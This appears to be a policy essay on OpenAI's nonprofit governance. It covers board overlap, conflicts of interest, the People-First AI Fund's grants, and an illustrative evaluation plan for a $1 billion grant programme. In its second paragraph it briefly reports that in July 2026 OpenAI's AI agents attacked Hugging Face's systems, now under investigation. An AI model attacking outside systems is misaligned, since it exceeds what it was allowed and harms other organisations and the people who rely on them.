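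Two directors can ask awkward questions, but the other nine can outvote them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In one apparent counterexample, an earlier board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of that board soon left. This suggests that the board had real legal power but that using it was very hard.

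*OpenAI Report Card* also objects to business deals in which directors may have a personal interest. Its main example is a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. It says Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. That is a good reason to leave approval of the contract to directors without such shares, though it doesn't show that the contract was bad for OpenAI. The campaigners also doubt that a few part-time directors can oversee safety at OpenAI, and they point to July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general is investigating that attack, and the findings may show how well the safety committee did its job.

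In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, written before the final terms existed, OpenAI (2025) responded to an earlier petition by denying that it had neglected its legal duties and saying it would continue to comply fully. A defender of the shared board could also argue that directors who know the business are more likely to notice a dangerous product than outsiders who meet four times a year. That is a fair argument for some overlap, but it doesn't require nine of the eleven directors to be shared.

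Outside advisers have had little formal power. In 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a temporary commission whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. WTOP News reported that the commission recommended far more money for the nonprofit and extensive consultation with communities about how AI affects them, but that its advice was not binding. The nonprofit has since greatly expanded its giving, as the commission wanted, but the money came from the reorganisation and the board still makes the decisions.

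Two of the three programme heads announced in March 2026 also came from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba co-founded it, and Anna Makanju, who runs the work with civil society, was one of its vice-presidents. The third, Jacob Trefethen, who runs the health programme, came from Coefficient Giving, Observer reported. Zaremba's experience should help him judge technical grants, but he is choosing which independent evaluators will examine models made by his former colleagues.

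An evaluator should check more than the grants. In an Associated Press report, Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as intended matters just as much, and that tax forms are poorly suited to showing this. A decision to delay one dangerous model could prevent more harm than a year of grants. The safety committee could publish how often it has asked for a delay, what it asked the company to fix, and whether the company did so, leaving out details that would help attackers.

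### Trusting 163 organisations

The People-First AI Fund's 2026 round gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000 each. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can choose any AI product or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation. That freedom makes it harder to accuse the Foundation of buying customers for OpenAI.

Donors have good reasons to trust grantees in this way. A legal aid office in Bakersfield, California, knows better than a donor whether it needs translation software or another lawyer. Reports for donors also take staff time. If each grantee spent $15,000 worth of it on them, the total would be about $2.4 million, or 5% of the fund. Freedom is especially valuable to the local newsrooms among the grantees because they may have to report on AI companies. Even so, a newsroom that hopes for another grant may hesitate to criticise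 OpenAI.

The drawback is that nobody can say exactly what the money bought. If the legal aid office adds the grant to its general budget and helps 500 more tenants, the cause could be the new software, the extra lawyer or a change in the law. The grantees' aims also differ too much for their results to be added together. The Nashville Jazz Workshop wants to make its concert archive searchable, while JustFix, in New York, wants to help tenants understand their rent records and fight eviction.

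One of the Foundation's own examples shows the difficulty. The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina used AI for office work and helped schools double their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The number of students receiving mental health services tripled. These figures are impressive, but they describe work done before the 2026 grant was announced and don't show what would have happened without AI. Much of the extra revenue is also a cost to taxpayers.

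The Foundation could measure the effect of the whole programme without telling grantees how to spend the money. It could choose among equally good applicants by lottery and ask all of them to report a result each had chosen before the draw. The results would differ in kind, so evaluators would compare percentage changes. Suppose these changes typically vary by 30 percentage points from one organisation to the next. With 163 winners and 163 losers, the comparison could reliably detect an average gain of about 9 points. Evaluators would learn little about any single grantee, and organisations might choose results that were easy to improve.

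### An evaluation plan for $1 billion

A distributor with more varied projects needs a plan before it makes its first grant. The budget below is illustrative, as are its goals.

| Use | Budget | Goal set in advance | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for displaced workers | $300 million | $1,500 more in earnings per person in the second year | Lottery among applicants |
| Cash for very poor households | $250 million | 10% higher spending after 18 months | Lottery for which villages get paid first |
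| Defences against epidemics and cyberattacks | $200 million | Half as many serious attacks on hospitals, and similar goals for other projects | Lottery among hospitals that apply |
| Safety research | $200 million | Two leading developers use the funded methods within three years | Forecasts with and without the grant, and a lottery among similar projects |
| Evaluation | $50 million | All results published on time | Outside audit |

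Each project should have one main goal. If 40 projects each measured five results, and each result had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about ten would look like successes even if none had worked. With one main result per project, about two would. Evaluators can still study the other results, as long as they don't change the main result to whichever one looks best.

**Lotteries and staged payments.** The distributor could start the help for workers with $30 million, enough for 6,000 places at $5,000 each. If 12,000 suitable people applied, it would choose among them by lottery. It should also accept a larger share of applicants in some counties than in others, as in the French trial, to check whether the help harms other jobseekers. Further payments of $90 million and $180 million would depend on the results.

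Suppose earnings typically differ by $20,000 from one person to the next. With 6,000 people in each group, the estimated gain would usually be within about $700 of the true one. The distributor could then fix these rules in advance:

- If the estimated gain is at least $1,500, it pays the next $90 million.
- If the gain is between $500 and $1,500, it changes the programme and pays for one more trial of the same size.
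- If the gain is below $500, it stops.

A useless programme would have about one chance in twelve of getting another trial and almost no chance of getting the $90 million. A programme that truly raised earnings by $1,500 would have about an even chance of falling just short on its first attempt, which is why the middle rule is needed. The main weakness is that results would take about three years, and by then AI might have changed the jobs people were training for.

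Safety research needs different rules, because a year without a disaster is almost no evidence that a grant worked. The distributor could pay for one year at a time and continue only if an independent team can reproduce the main result. It should stop funding the work if the method fails on newer models or if developers would now pay for it themselves.

**Independent evaluators.** The distributor should put the $50 million for evaluation into a separate account at the start, so that managers can't cut it after a bad result. An outside panel should choose the evaluators for a fixed term, and the evaluators should be free to publish without permission. They should have no stake in the companies or grantees they study. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would rule out anyone who owns OpenAI shares.

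Before paying out any money, the distributor should list every grant on a public website with its goal and the date when results are due, so that anyone can see which results are missing. Managers also need a reason to report failure honestly. A manager who loses her whole budget when a project fails will be tempted to keep it going. The distributor could instead let her use half of the unspent money for a new project and give the other half as cash to very poor households.

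The board should either follow the stopping rules or publish its reasons for breaking them within 60 days. Writing this requirement into the charter would give someone suing for breach of contract a specific term to enforce. The distributor should also set aside enough money from the start to let workers finish any course they have begun if funding stops, since they are not to blame for a low average result.
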